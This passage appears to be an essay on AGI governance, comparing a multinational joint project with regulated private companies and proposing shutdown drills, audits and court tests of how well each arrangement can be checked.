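*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a compromise in which regulated companies develop AGI and people around the world own shares in them. This would spread the profits, but it would spread control only if the shares carried effective votes. Intelsat for AGI has the same problem with its company investors.

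Some measures can protect against misuse by insiders without making misuse by outsiders easier. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that the public should know what the latest systems can do and be able to criticise the people making decisions about them, while the weights are kept from terrorists. He points out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress even though Soviet spies had infiltrated it. Either a single project or a private company could adopt this kind of openness.

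The choice between one project and several companies depends partly on how far apart developers would be once AI did most of the research. If the second-best company stayed only a few months behind the leader, it could check the leader's claims and offer customers an alternative. If the leader gained a lead equivalent to several years, its rivals would be little help, and a project with several governments in charge would look much safer.

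The case for a joint project also depends on whether the other founders could stop it without American cooperation. They could test this with a drill. Officials from Japan or Germany would try to shut down a data centre in Texas while its staff pretended to resist, and auditors who answered to several governments would search the project's records for a large, unauthorised use of a model. If either group failed, the other founders' votes would offer little protection.

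For a system of private companies, the equivalent test is how quickly a court can overturn an abusive decision. A company that wins its case after a year may already have lost its customers and its place at the frontier.
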